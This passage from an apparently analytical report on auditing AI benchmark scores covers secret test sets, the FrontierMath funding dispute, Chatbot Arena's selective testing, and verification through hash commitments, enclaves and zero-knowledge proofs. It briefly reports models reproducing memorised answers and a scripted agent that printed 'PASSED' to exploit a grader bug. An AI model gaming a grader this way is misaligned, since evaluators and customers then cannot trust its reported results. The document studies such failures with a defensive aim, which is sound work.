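Chen could do this work because Neuronpedia had stored the texts, the activations and each scorer's yes-or-no answers, and the scoring code was public. The site had not stored which tokens were marked, so Chen had to rebuild the marks from the code. The main result depends on that reconstruction.

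The stored runs allowed an indirect check of the number of marks on the inactive texts. The software shuffles the texts with a random number generator whose state depends on how many marks it has just placed. When Chen ran the public code for all 2,030 stored runs, it reproduced the order of the texts every time. With the number of marks off by one, the order matched in only 18% of runs. This is strong evidence that the public code has the right number. The 30% line for active texts involves no randomness, so Chen could check it only against the code. Nobody outside Neuronpedia knows exactly which version of that code the site ran in 2025.

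Storing a list of marked positions with each text would have avoided all this. The stored answers were also useful for checking the scores. Neuronpedia's displayed score differed from Chen's recomputed score in 112 of the 1,001 runs in the first GPT-2 sample. In the item records, a field recording whether the scorer was correct contradicted the scorer's answer on 172 of 25,011 items. Using that field instead of the answers would have lowered the average from 0.838 to 0.821.

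Chen promises to release the audit's code, registered plans and item-level results on publication. Until then, outsiders can check the arguments and the public inputs but would have to rebuild much of the analysis.

### Random networks and random features

A score can pass Chen's test and still be weak evidence of what a model has learned. Chen cites two other 2026 studies, by Heap and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues, which found that autoencoders built on networks with random weights, or with random feature directions, score close to properly trained ones.

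Even an untrained network receives different numbers for "ocean" and "car", so one of its features may be active mainly on "ocean". A description that names the word will then predict the feature well, although the network has learned nothing about oceans. Shuffling the descriptions tests whether the score depends on the right explanation, and scoring a random network tests whether it depends on training. A paper that presents its features as discoveries about a trained model needs both comparisons.

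### Explanations that highlight inputs

Some explanations highlight the parts of an input, such as words or pixels, that mattered most to one output, rather than describing a component in words. A common way to score them is to remove the highlighted parts and measure how much the output changes.

The score depends on how the highlighted part of the input is removed. Suppose a model gives "The film was not good" a 90% probability of being negative, and the explanation highlights "not". Deleting the word leaves "The film was good", and the probability might fall to 5%. Replacing it with a blank symbol still marks a missing word, and the probability might fall only to 60%. The same explanation would then score 85 points with deletion but 30 with replacement. In images, the removed pixels might be replaced with black, a blur or the average colour.

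Each replacement can also produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data. The output may then change because the input is unusual rather than because it lost important information. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen words or pixels in the same way gives a baseline for this effect. To check such a score, an outsider needs the replacement rule, the number of parts replaced, the model's outputs before and after, and the random baseline.

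## Secret test sets: the case for them and the case against

Outsiders found most of the faults described so far because they could read the test items, the stored outputs or the scoring code. But developers can read published items too, and their models may learn the answers. Some benchmark makers therefore keep part or all of a test secret, which makes cheating more difficult but also means scores are harder to check.

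### How public items lose their value

Once a question and its answer enter a model's training data, a correct reply may show only that the model remembers the answer. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites an early sign of this from the programming site Codeforces, where GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The recent problems may have been somewhat harder, but the gap is too wide to be luck. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Verified and found three leading models reproducing memorized fixes.

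Test items can leak even if they are kept off the internet. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, the tester has to send every question there, and the developer may log it. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, recommend treating a test as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it to a model. Many providers let customers turn logging off, but the tester still has to trust the provider to comply and every colleague to use the right setting.

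Another reason for secrecy is that, even if no item leaks, a developer who knows what a benchmark covers and how it marks answers can train a model on thousands of similar questions. The score may then rise much more than the model's usefulness. Hiding the items doesn't prevent this, so a tester would also have to hide the rules or make them hard to predict.

Reusing a public test doesn't always do much damage. Sculley and colleagues were surprised by a result on ImageNet, whose test images had been used in a very large number of papers. When researchers collected new images, the models ranked in nearly the same order as they had on the original ones. But those models had learned from a fixed set of training images, whereas a language model may have trained on the test itself.

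### Hidden rules in economic theory

Truong and colleagues support their case for secrecy with theoretical work on people who game the rules used to judge them. Two of the results they use support narrower conclusions than "keep the test secret".

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies a tester who publishes a rule for accepting applicants, who can then pay to look better than they are. For benchmarks, suppose half of all models are good and half are weak, and the tester wants to certify only the good ones. A certificate is worth 1 to a developer, and tuning a weak model until it looks good costs 0.5.

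1. If the tester certifies every model that looks good, the developer of a weak model can gain 1 by spending 0.5. All such developers tune their models, so the tester can't tell good from weak and is right about only half of them.
2. Suppose the tester instead announces that a model that looks weak will still get a certificate half the time. Tuning now raises the chance from 0.5 to 1. That gain only just covers the cost, so developers don't bother.
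3. The tester now certifies all the good models and half of the weak ones, and is right 75% of the time.

Everyone in this example knows the rule and the odds, and only the outcome of the draw is unknown. Braverman and Garg dismiss secrecy as impractical because some information always leaks. They also assume that applicants differ on a single measure and that gaming never improves real ability, although training on similar questions often teaches a model something. The tester also has to keep its promise even though, once nobody tunes, it can see which models are weak and would do better by rejecting them all. Developers who expect this will go back to tuning. A regulator would also struggle to defend giving two identical models different results.

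*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines uncertainty about how much each task counts. Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to coding and factual accuracy. A developer will put all its effort into whichever is easier to improve, and only the developer knows which that is. Suppose instead that the benchmark's owner announces two possible weightings, 80/20 and 20/80, and chooses between them at random. The average weights are still equal, but a developer that worked only on coding might find that coding counts for just 20%, so a cautious developer will work on both.

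This scheme can beat every open scheme the paper considers, but only if the developer dislikes risk. Otherwise, only the average weights matter and the lottery achieves nothing. An open scheme also does better if the developer has no private knowledge of its costs, or if the owner doesn't care much about balance. Unlike Braverman and Garg's lottery, this one still works if the owner makes no advance promise about the odds.

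Both papers therefore support an announced lottery over known rules, but neither shows that a fixed rule known only to its owner is best. Truong and colleagues' appendix cites studies that found problems with fixed hidden rules. In one, secrecy made the tester's decisions less accurate. In another, applicants shared their results to work out the rule, which gave some groups an advantage over others. Similarly, a developer allowed many submissions to a benchmark could learn more about its hidden test than a developer allowed only one.

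### Robustness before reproducibility

Sculley and colleagues go further than most defenders of secrecy. If the field has to choose, they would put robustness, meaning results that leaks can't inflate, ahead of reproducibility. They argue that people want to know whether a model can handle problems unlike any it has seen, and that a problem can test this only once. A fixed test will leak if it is public, but outsiders can't repeat it if it is secret.

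The paper, written mostly by employees of the AI competition site Kaggle, proposes repeating the same evaluation procedure with new tests. In a competition, hundreds or thousands of teams attempt the same new task at the same time. They can submit their models to Kaggle, which runs them without network access so that the teams never see the hidden test. Some competitions use tests whose answers aren't available until after the teams submit. In one, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before laboratories had determined them. Another freezes the submitted models for three months, then tests them on software problems reported during that time.

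Repeating a test procedure with different tasks can reproduce a finding but not an exact score, so this approach suits buyers better than regulators who use a fixed pass mark.

The proposal also suits Kaggle, which Google owns. It works best for models whose developers will hand them over, but most of the leading models run only on their developers' servers. Under the paper's rule, a set of questions used to test those models is used up after one round.

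Hidden data can have faults too. In a Kaggle competition on radio signals from space, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels and left the timestamps in place, so competitors could predict the labels from the timestamps. Sculley and colleagues point out that thousands of teams working on the same data find such leaks quickly, which is an argument for letting many people examine at least part of a test.

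### FrontierMath and its sponsor

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that it kept unpublished. The mathematicians who wrote them signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in online editors. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support.

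The following month a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many contributors had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role before the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions except for those in a holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI therefore controlled which outsiders could audit the test.

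Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Forum users replied that a company can benefit without training on a test, by running it often and keeping whichever changes raise the score. Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI how it had used its access, but had received no answer by publication. An OpenAI researcher later wrote that the company had not used the problems to guide o3's development. By this account, OpenAI downloaded them long after it had fixed the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. If accurate, this account answers the forum users' objection, but outsiders couldn't check it.

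Epoch's lead mathematician believed the 25% score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test on the holdout set. Epoch's descriptions of that set were inconsistent. Besiroglu first called it "unseen-by-OpenAI", while the lead mathematician said Epoch was still developing it. Epoch's later statement said the set would have 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. A company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them, so withholding only the solutions is weaker protection than the word "unseen" suggests.

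Scores for another OpenAI model, o3-mini, also differed. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported over 32% at the high reasoning setting with a Python tool, while Epoch got 11% with its own scaffold. Different scaffolds or prompts could explain much of the gap, but outsiders couldn't check this by running the full test themselves, as they could with a public benchmark.

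The secrecy also left errors in place. A notice dated May 11, 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By then, people had been quoting FrontierMath scores for a year and a half. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) shows that in June Epoch corrected 123 problems in the three easier tiers and removed 5 more, together about 43% of the 300 problems in those tiers. It also corrected 12 of the hardest problems and removed 7.

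Outsiders can check a published test set for errors, though publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will find them sooner. Wrong answers in MMLU's key went uncorrected for years although anybody could read them. But an outsider posted an audit of SWE-Bench Pro within a day of OpenAI recommending it. With FrontierMath, almost everyone had to wait for Epoch to check its own work.

### Chatbot Arena and private testing

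Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed test set. Users type their own prompts and then vote between two unnamed models, so memorizing old prompts is of limited use. The dispute over Arena was about how the site treated different developers.

Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on the site and published a score only for the strongest. They also cite research showing that the site included closed models in match-ups more often than open-weight models and kept them on the site longer. Developers learn from each match-up what real users ask, so a company with more match-ups has more data for tuning its next model.

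Testing many versions and publishing the best can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but chance gives their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release gradually correct this, but readers of the leaderboard don't know how many versions the developer tried. If some versions really are better, choosing the best is ordinary product development, though it still favours companies that can afford more attempts.

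The Arena team replied in April 2025 that it isn't unfair to other developers if one chooses to submit more models, and invited all developers to submit more. It also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models makes no sense because the public can't try them. That is a fair reason to withhold the scores until release, but not to withhold the number of attempts.

That month, the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard also turned out to differ from the one Meta had released publicly. The Arena team changed its policies in response. Keeping the questions secret would not have prevented this, because the problem was that users didn't know which model had earned the score.

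### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, propose a compromise in which a benchmark's content is private and regularly refreshed, while its design is fully public. Content is the material used to run the benchmark, including the questions and answer keys. Design is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, together with the evidence that it does so.

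They compare five existing tests with this ideal.

| Test | What is private | What is public | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college admissions test | Questions in current use | Test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades | People forget questions, but a server can log them all |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Test images, often even after the test | Protocols, error measures and detailed reports | Outsiders see little of the specific tasks |
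| SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboards | Datasets and thresholds | General methods and subject areas | Scale AI also supplies training data to AI developers |
| Chatbot Arena | Prompts, until users write them | Voting data and the rating formula | Unequal access and selective publication |
| Stanford's HELM | Almost nothing, except some medical items | Prompts, outputs, scores and scoring scripts | Models can train on the items |

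The SAT and NIST's tests come closest to the ideal, but neither is a perfect guide for language models. Memory is one difference, and another is that the College Board has studies linking SAT scores to students' later grades, while few AI benchmarks have comparable evidence of what their scores predict. Vendors submit their face recognition software to NIST, so the test images don't have to leave the agency, but testing a hosted language model requires sending the questions to its developer.

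SEAL shows why a public design may not be enough. Scale AI could describe its methods truthfully and still write test questions that resemble the training data it sells to some of the developers it ranks. Comparing the questions with the training data would show whether they are similar, but both are private. Chatbot Arena uses new prompts rather than hidden ones, so it isn't a good example of secrecy.

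### Is the scoring rule content or design?

The proposal is unclear about whether scoring rules should be private. Its definition of private content includes the rule for matching outputs to the answer key and the method of combining marks into a score. But according to other passages, benchmark makers should publish their "scoring criteria" and "scoring methods".

A developer could reconcile these statements by publishing a general description, such as "accuracy on expert-written questions", and keeping the code private, but readers couldn't check a score from that description alone. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the same outputs scored from 60% to 78% depending on how the rule extracted answers and treated missing ones. "Accuracy" would describe all of those results, so a reader needs the code to know which one the developer reported.

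Truong and colleagues justify hiding how scores are combined by pointing to Chatbot Arena, where developers can optimise for a public, unchanging rating formula. But a company could test 27 versions and publish the best one without knowing the formula, because it would only have to compare their scores. Hiding the formula would also let the benchmark's owner change the weights unnoticed after seeing the results. Truong and colleagues themselves praise HELM for publishing its scoring scripts.

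The better version of the proposal would keep the questions and answer keys private but publish the scoring code and averaging method. The case for keeping a pass mark secret is stronger, because developers who know it can stop improving a model as soon as it passes. Even then, the tester should set the mark before testing and publish it afterwards.

### What partial publication lets outsiders check

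Many benchmark makers publish part of a test, or publish it late.

| Practice | What an outsider can check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the final test set hidden | The task description, any public practice items and, if released, the scoring code | Wrong keys stay hidden, and developers learn about the test from repeated scores |
| Renew the items regularly | Whether a model does worse on new items than on old ones | The new items may be harder or easier, or already online |
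| Publish retired items | Everything about a past round, including its errors | People may act on a wrong score before anyone corrects it |
| Release a sample | The format, the difficulty and some of the answers | The sample may be unrepresentative or unusually well checked |

Some benchmarks use both public and secret questions. LiveBench adds and updates questions every month, using sources such as news articles and recent papers, and holds back the latest ones. FACTS Grounding publishes half of its test set and hides the rest. If the halves are equally hard, a model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it. The hidden half may also contain errors that outsiders can't see, but finding many errors in the public half would suggest that the hidden half has many too.

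The value of a public sample depends on its size and on who picks it. According to Our World in Data, only 12 FrontierMath problems are public, mainly so that researchers can see how the evaluation works. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, a random sample of 12 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one faulty problem. But an expert would still have to notice the error, and a benchmark's owner who picks the sample by hand can choose the most carefully checked problems.

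First Proof (2026), a test of research mathematics, shows how publishing test problems after use can work. Its third round, in October 2026, gave five AI systems ten new problems. Thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions a few days later. On October 14, First Proof released the problems, the human and AI solutions, the code, the referees' reports, the costs and the system logs. Outsiders can now dispute any mark, and the next round will use new problems.

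Comparing rounds is harder. The best system solved nine of ten problems in October, two more than in the previous round, but the problems were different, so some of the gain may reflect easier problems or luck. First Proof also began deducting marks for wrong answers, which might lead a system to leave some problems blank. Regrading old outputs can't correct for these differences. To compare the rounds properly, researchers would have to run the same version of a system on both sets, but by then the older set is public.

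A few tests can publish their items from the start. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026, so there was no answer key to leak. A model has to write its answer in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof, and the harness is public. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Parts of a solution may still be in the literature, and a problem becomes much less useful as a test once someone publishes its solution. Few subjects have open questions whose answers a computer can check.

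### Separate reasons for separate secrets

Arguments for secrecy often treat a benchmark as a single object, but its parts carry different risks.

The case for secrecy is strongest for test items, because a model may memorize them and a hosted model can't be tested without receiving them. The case weakens once the maintainers stop using an item, because publishing it then does little harm unless its replacement is a close copy.

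Answer keys are easier to protect than questions, because the tester can mark the outputs on its own computers and never send the key to the developer. Hiding only the key lets outsiders judge whether the questions are clear and relevant. But it gives limited protection when a developer can work out the answers, and it prevents outsiders from directly finding errors in the key. A tester can reduce the second problem by showing the key to independent experts under a confidentiality agreement, provided that no sponsor can veto the choice of experts.

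Grader code such as an answer extractor or averaging script reveals hardly any answers, so the contamination argument doesn't apply to it. Publishing the code gives other people a chance to report bugs. It could also help a developer exploit a bug like the one the scripted agent exploited by printing "PASSED" on SWE-Bench Pro, but an agent might find the same bug without seeing the code. The hidden tests in a coding benchmark are also code, but they serve as the answer key, so they need the same protection as any other key while the benchmark is in use.

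A developer that knows which model grades the answers could train its own model to score well with that judge, for example by making its replies longer if the judge gives longer replies higher scores. Hiding the judge's name makes this harder, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing whether the judge comes from one of the companies it is ranking, or whether a change of judge version explains a sudden change in scores.

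A maintainer could instead name several judges in advance and draw one at random after developers submit their models. This is closer to the lotteries in the economic papers than permanent secrecy is. The same judge would have to grade every model in a round, and the maintainer should then publish its name and exact version while outsiders can still run it.

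## Checking a score without publishing the test

Several methods let outsiders check part of a score while the questions, the model or both stay hidden, so readers don't have to rely entirely on the tester's word.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 unpublished questions about computer security, and a developer sells access to a model but keeps its weights private. The evaluator reports that the model scored 82%. A customer who wants to rely on that score needs to know whether the evaluator used the questions it had prepared, whether the developer ran the model it sells, and whether 82% is the correct result.

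### Why both sides want privacy

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outsiders can't evaluate closed models well unless both parties can keep secrets, and that existing methods mostly protect the developer. They define the problem with sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator requires. P_E and R_M are the same things with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

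P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The developer in the example hides its weights because they cost a lot to train and a thief could copy them. The evaluator hides its questions to prevent contamination, and because some questions about hacking could help an attacker. Yet the evaluator needs to know exactly which version it is testing, since a developer could submit one version and sell another. It may also need a version without safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The developer may want to see the questions its model failed before the evaluator publishes a bad score.

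Some of these conflicts are easy to settle. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. Hiding the questions is harder because the evaluator normally has to send them to the developer's servers. Bucknall and colleagues note that this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, not the fully hidden one.

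The case for privacy is strongest for weights and for questions still in use. Bucknall and colleagues also list less respectable motives, which access rules need not protect, such as hiding training data to avoid copyright claims or obscuring the model version so that a different one can be tested.

### A fingerprint made before the run

The method that takes the least work uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. With SHA-256, a common hash function, changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows how to make two different files that produce the same string.

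1. The evaluator puts the questions, answer key and scoring code into one file, along with the exact version and prompt of any judge. It adds a long random string and hashes the file.
2. It publishes the hash, with a date, before the run.
3. It runs the test and announces the 82%.
4. When it retires the questions, it publishes the file. Anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the published string.

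A match shows that the file hasn't changed since the evaluator published the hash. The evaluator therefore can't have rewritten the key after seeing the model's answers, or dropped questions that a favoured model got wrong. The random string prevents guessing. Without it, someone who knew everything in the file except the answers to ten four-option questions could hash all 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible keys and see which one matched.

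The evaluator can also reveal part of the file early. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the general tool, a commitment. This is a short fingerprint that fixes a large body of data and lets the owner later prove what the data contains at chosen positions. To build one, the evaluator hashes each question separately with its own random string, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. For 1,000 questions, proving that a particular question was in the set takes ten extra hashes. Choosing which questions to reveal by public draw would prevent the evaluator from picking an unusually clean sample.

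All this takes a few seconds of computing, but the customer still has to trust that the evaluator used that file in the run, reported the outputs honestly and will eventually open the file. An evaluator could also publish 20 fingerprints for 20 versions of a test and later open only the most convenient one. A public log with a single entry for each test would expose this. The developer can hash its weights in the same way to give its model the kind of identifier that Bucknall and colleagues suggest.

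### Secure hardware that reports what it ran

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also holds a secret signing key, which it uses to certify what the enclave is running. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for a developer and an evaluator who don't trust each other.

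1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement containing that key and a hash of the image, and both parties check it.
2. The developer encrypts its weights and the evaluator encrypts its questions and scoring code, so that only this enclave can read them.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single total score.
4. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the code. The statement goes into a public log.
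5. Customers can later use the model inside another enclave, which stops if the weights don't match the audited ones.

This design hides the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. Its cost was high in the prototype, which ran Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's enclaves with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics processor (GPU) |
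|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

If each of the 1,000 security questions used 500 tokens, the enclave would take about 75 hours and cost $29, while the GPU would take 41 minutes and cost 60 cents, making the enclave about 48 times as expensive. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares an ordinary processor with a GPU. Most of the slowdown comes from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave was 10% slower than ordinary cores. Newer GPUs have their own secure mode, and Schnabl and colleagues estimate that using one could cut the overhead to about five times, but they didn't test this.

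The accuracy gap arose instead because the researchers compressed the model's weights to 4 bits and shortened its context to fit it into the enclave. Their protocol lets an enclave certify that a compressed model came from a particular full model, so that the developer can sell the full one. But the certificate doesn't show that the two models are equally accurate, and in the prototype their accuracy differed by 7.5 points.

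Everyone must trust the chip's maker, and researchers have broken several kinds of enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on chips from different makers, so that readers can choose which maker's signature to trust. This makes a false score harder to pass off, but each extra chip is another place where the weights or questions could leak. Because only the total leaves the enclave, outsiders can't dispute individual marks. A regulator agrees to the questions and the scoring code beforehand, so the public depends on the regulator to notice any faults.

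### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, and doesn't depend on any chip maker. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied such proofs to benchmarks. In this system, a developer can prove that its model reaches a stated accuracy on public questions while keeping the model's weights private.

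*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes an exchange that can be used when the test questions are secret. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, and the evaluator sends a question. The developer returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The evaluator checks the proof, then marks the answer. This keeps the weights secret from the evaluator, but the developer still sees every question because it has to run the model on them.

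Much of a model's work consists of adding up long lists of products. Many of the proof systems for large models rely on a method called sumcheck, which lets a short check cover billions of multiplications. For example, the positions in the list 3, 1, 4, 2 can be labeled with two bits, x and y, so that the formula f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y gives all four numbers. The prover has committed to f and claims that the numbers add up to 10.

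1. The prover adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 4 + 2x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 4 and 6, add up to 10.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, at which the line equals 14. The prover sends f(5, y) = 8 − 2y, and the verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 8 and 6, add up to 14.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 3, at which this second line equals 2. The prover opens the commitment to show that f(5, 3) is indeed 2.

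A prover who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false line in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so the false line would almost certainly give a wrong value at the randomly chosen point, and opening the commitment would expose the error. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, so a list of about a billion numbers needs only 30.

The proof requires exact arithmetic, but models normally use rounded decimals. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore converts the model to whole numbers. It calculates with remainders after division by a prime of about 2.1 billion, so results that are too large wrap around, just as 3 + 5 becomes 1 if only the remainder after division by 7 counts. The system also has to prove that no intermediate result grew too large, because a cheat could otherwise exploit the wrap-around.

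The resources needed for these proofs have fallen quickly. The table combines figures from Solberg, NanoZK, and Xia and colleagues with figures for ZK-DeepSeek, which a different Wang (2025) presents in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*. The figures for FlashProve, Anthropic's system, come from Solberg, whose company develops Sable.

| System | Model | Reported cost | Main limit |
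|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on one GPU | Slow |
| ZK-DeepSeek (2025) | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 204,138 seconds for one matrix multiplication | Timed parts of the model, not a whole answer |
| NanoZK (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | About 14 minutes for one pass | Projected from smaller tests |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | Doesn't hide the weights |
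| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 on one GPU | By default, checks one token per 1,024-token window |

These systems differ in hardware and in what they prove, so the table is not a ranking. Still, Sable needed 0.02 seconds per token for a 32-billion-parameter model, while zkLLM needed 0.39 seconds for a model less than half that size. Solberg puts the price of proving 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving all the answers in the example would cost about $8, if short questions were as efficient to prove as long ones. Producing a proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the same text, and the evaluator needs 19 seconds on one processor core to check it.

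Sable wouldn't suit the secretive developer, though. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. With one proof per question, the 1,000-question test would reach that number in 19 runs. FlashProve hides the weights. Checking one token is enough for a benchmark that asks for a single letter, but not for a written answer. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Solberg says it also can't detect that a developer cut a reply short.

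Like the enclave prototype, these systems certify a modified model. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On MMLU, the whole-number versions of two other Qwen models scored 1.4 and 1.6 points below the originals. The certified score therefore applies to the developer's product only if the developer sells the converted version. The customer must also trust the proof software. Anthropic's team has a computer-checked proof that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but it has only tested the programs that implement it, without proving them correct.

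### An outside evaluator with access

The developer can instead let selected evaluators work with the model under a contract. The evaluators bring their questions and expertise, the developer provides access and information, and the public gets a report. This provides no mathematical proof, so readers have to trust the evaluators' skill and independence. The evaluators have to trust the developer to provide the right version of the model and not to keep their questions.

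The main drawbacks are the time it takes skilled people and the risk of leaks. But people can investigate things that a fixed program can't. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing looks less impressive once you know that programmers had posted many TikZ animals online, which may have been in the model's training data. An evaluator with access to that data could check. Access to the probabilities behind each token saves repeated runs, and access to the model's internals allows stronger tests than reading its answers does.

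How much the public learns depends on the contract. If the developer can redact trade secrets, the evaluators should be free to say that something was removed and whether that affects their conclusions. If the developer can delay a report, customers may have to decide before they can read it. A veto is worse, because the developer may then allow mostly favourable reports to be published. Whoever paid for the test can also impose restrictions, as happened with FrontierMath.

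### A certified score can still be wrong

Suppose one of the 1,000 questions asks which port HTTPS uses, and the answer key gives 80 instead of 443. The fingerprint would match, because the mistake was already in the key when the fingerprint was made. The enclave would correctly certify that the scoring code compared the model's answer with 80, and the zero-knowledge proof would show that the model answered 443. The evaluator would mark a right answer wrong, and these checks would make the score look more reliable than it is.

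A fingerprint can preserve many errors in a test. One made of FrontierMath in 2024 would have preserved every error that Epoch corrected in 2026. Someone who knows the subject has to read the questions to find such errors. Of the four mechanisms, only the outside evaluator includes such a reader, and that reader has to be someone other than whoever wrote the questions.

Certification can prevent a provider from replacing a learned judge unnoticed. If the judge runs inside the enclave, its weights are part of the signed record. The evaluator needs a copy of those weights, so this doesn't work for a judge available only on its provider's servers. A zero-knowledge proof of the score would have to cover the judge's computation as well as the tested model's, which would roughly double the work if the two were the same size and read the same amount of text. Certification doesn't remove the judge's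 biases, so a score from a judge that favors long answers can still have a valid proof.

The certificates also don't show whether the model was trained on similar questions, or how many versions the developer tried before choosing one. A log that recorded every run before its result was known would show the number of versions tried.

### What reporting formats and official guidance ask for

Few benchmark makers will build enclaves, but all can keep better records. Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues released in June 2026, are a public format for those records. Earlier forms often failed because people had to fill them in by hand, so Evaluation Cards collect most of their information automatically and accept incomplete records. For a claim such as "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH", they also show the path from the family of tests down to the exact subset and metric.

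The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the format covers. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had no second result to compare it with. The format includes a heading for scoring and validation, but its reproducibility warning relies mainly on the tested model's settings, such as the temperature and the prompt template. A result could apparently avoid that warning without naming the judge that scored it.

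Official guidance says more about judges. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance cited earlier as NAAIMES, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. It advises evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate grading, because automation favours abilities that machines can easily mark. It also advises them to check the grader for bias and calibration, and to record every change to a prompt or rubric with the reason and its effect on the results. All models should be marked with the same criteria and graders, even if evaluators adapt the prompts to bring out each model's best performance. The guidance doesn't cover tests of AI agents in any depth, which is a large gap now that so many benchmarks test them.

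The network builds on AI 800-2, NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks, which informed its three principles for designing a test: comparability, resemblance to real use, and control of costs. Following either document is voluntary.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has more legal weight. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their legal duties under the AI Act. For the most capable models, those that may carry systemic risk, the code requires signatories' evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result isn't an artefact of the test's set-up), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

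| Document | Binding? | Learned evaluators | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards | No | General heading for scoring and validation | Anyone |
| International network's guidance | No | Checks against human graders, and for bias and calibration | The evaluator and its client, unless they publish |
| NIST AI 800-2 | No | Part of automated scoring in general | The evaluator and its client, unless they publish |
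| EU code of practice | For signatories; the AI Act binds regardless | General requirement of reproducibility | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |

None of these documents guarantees the public a full set of records for a score. The owner of a leaderboard could demand one, because developers want their models listed. Under the proposal "no leaderboard without an audit trail", a leaderboard would not show a score until its records could be checked. For a public test, these would include the prompts, outputs, scoring code and judge's replies. For a secret test, they could be a fingerprint published before the run, a log of every attempt, and stored outputs that independent experts can inspect in confidence, with a date for publishing the questions.

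Nearly all published results lack some of these records, so applying the rule strictly would empty most leaderboards. Large developers might also withdraw from a leaderboard with stricter requirements than others. A maintainer could start by labelling incomplete entries and set a date after which new entries must include all of these records.
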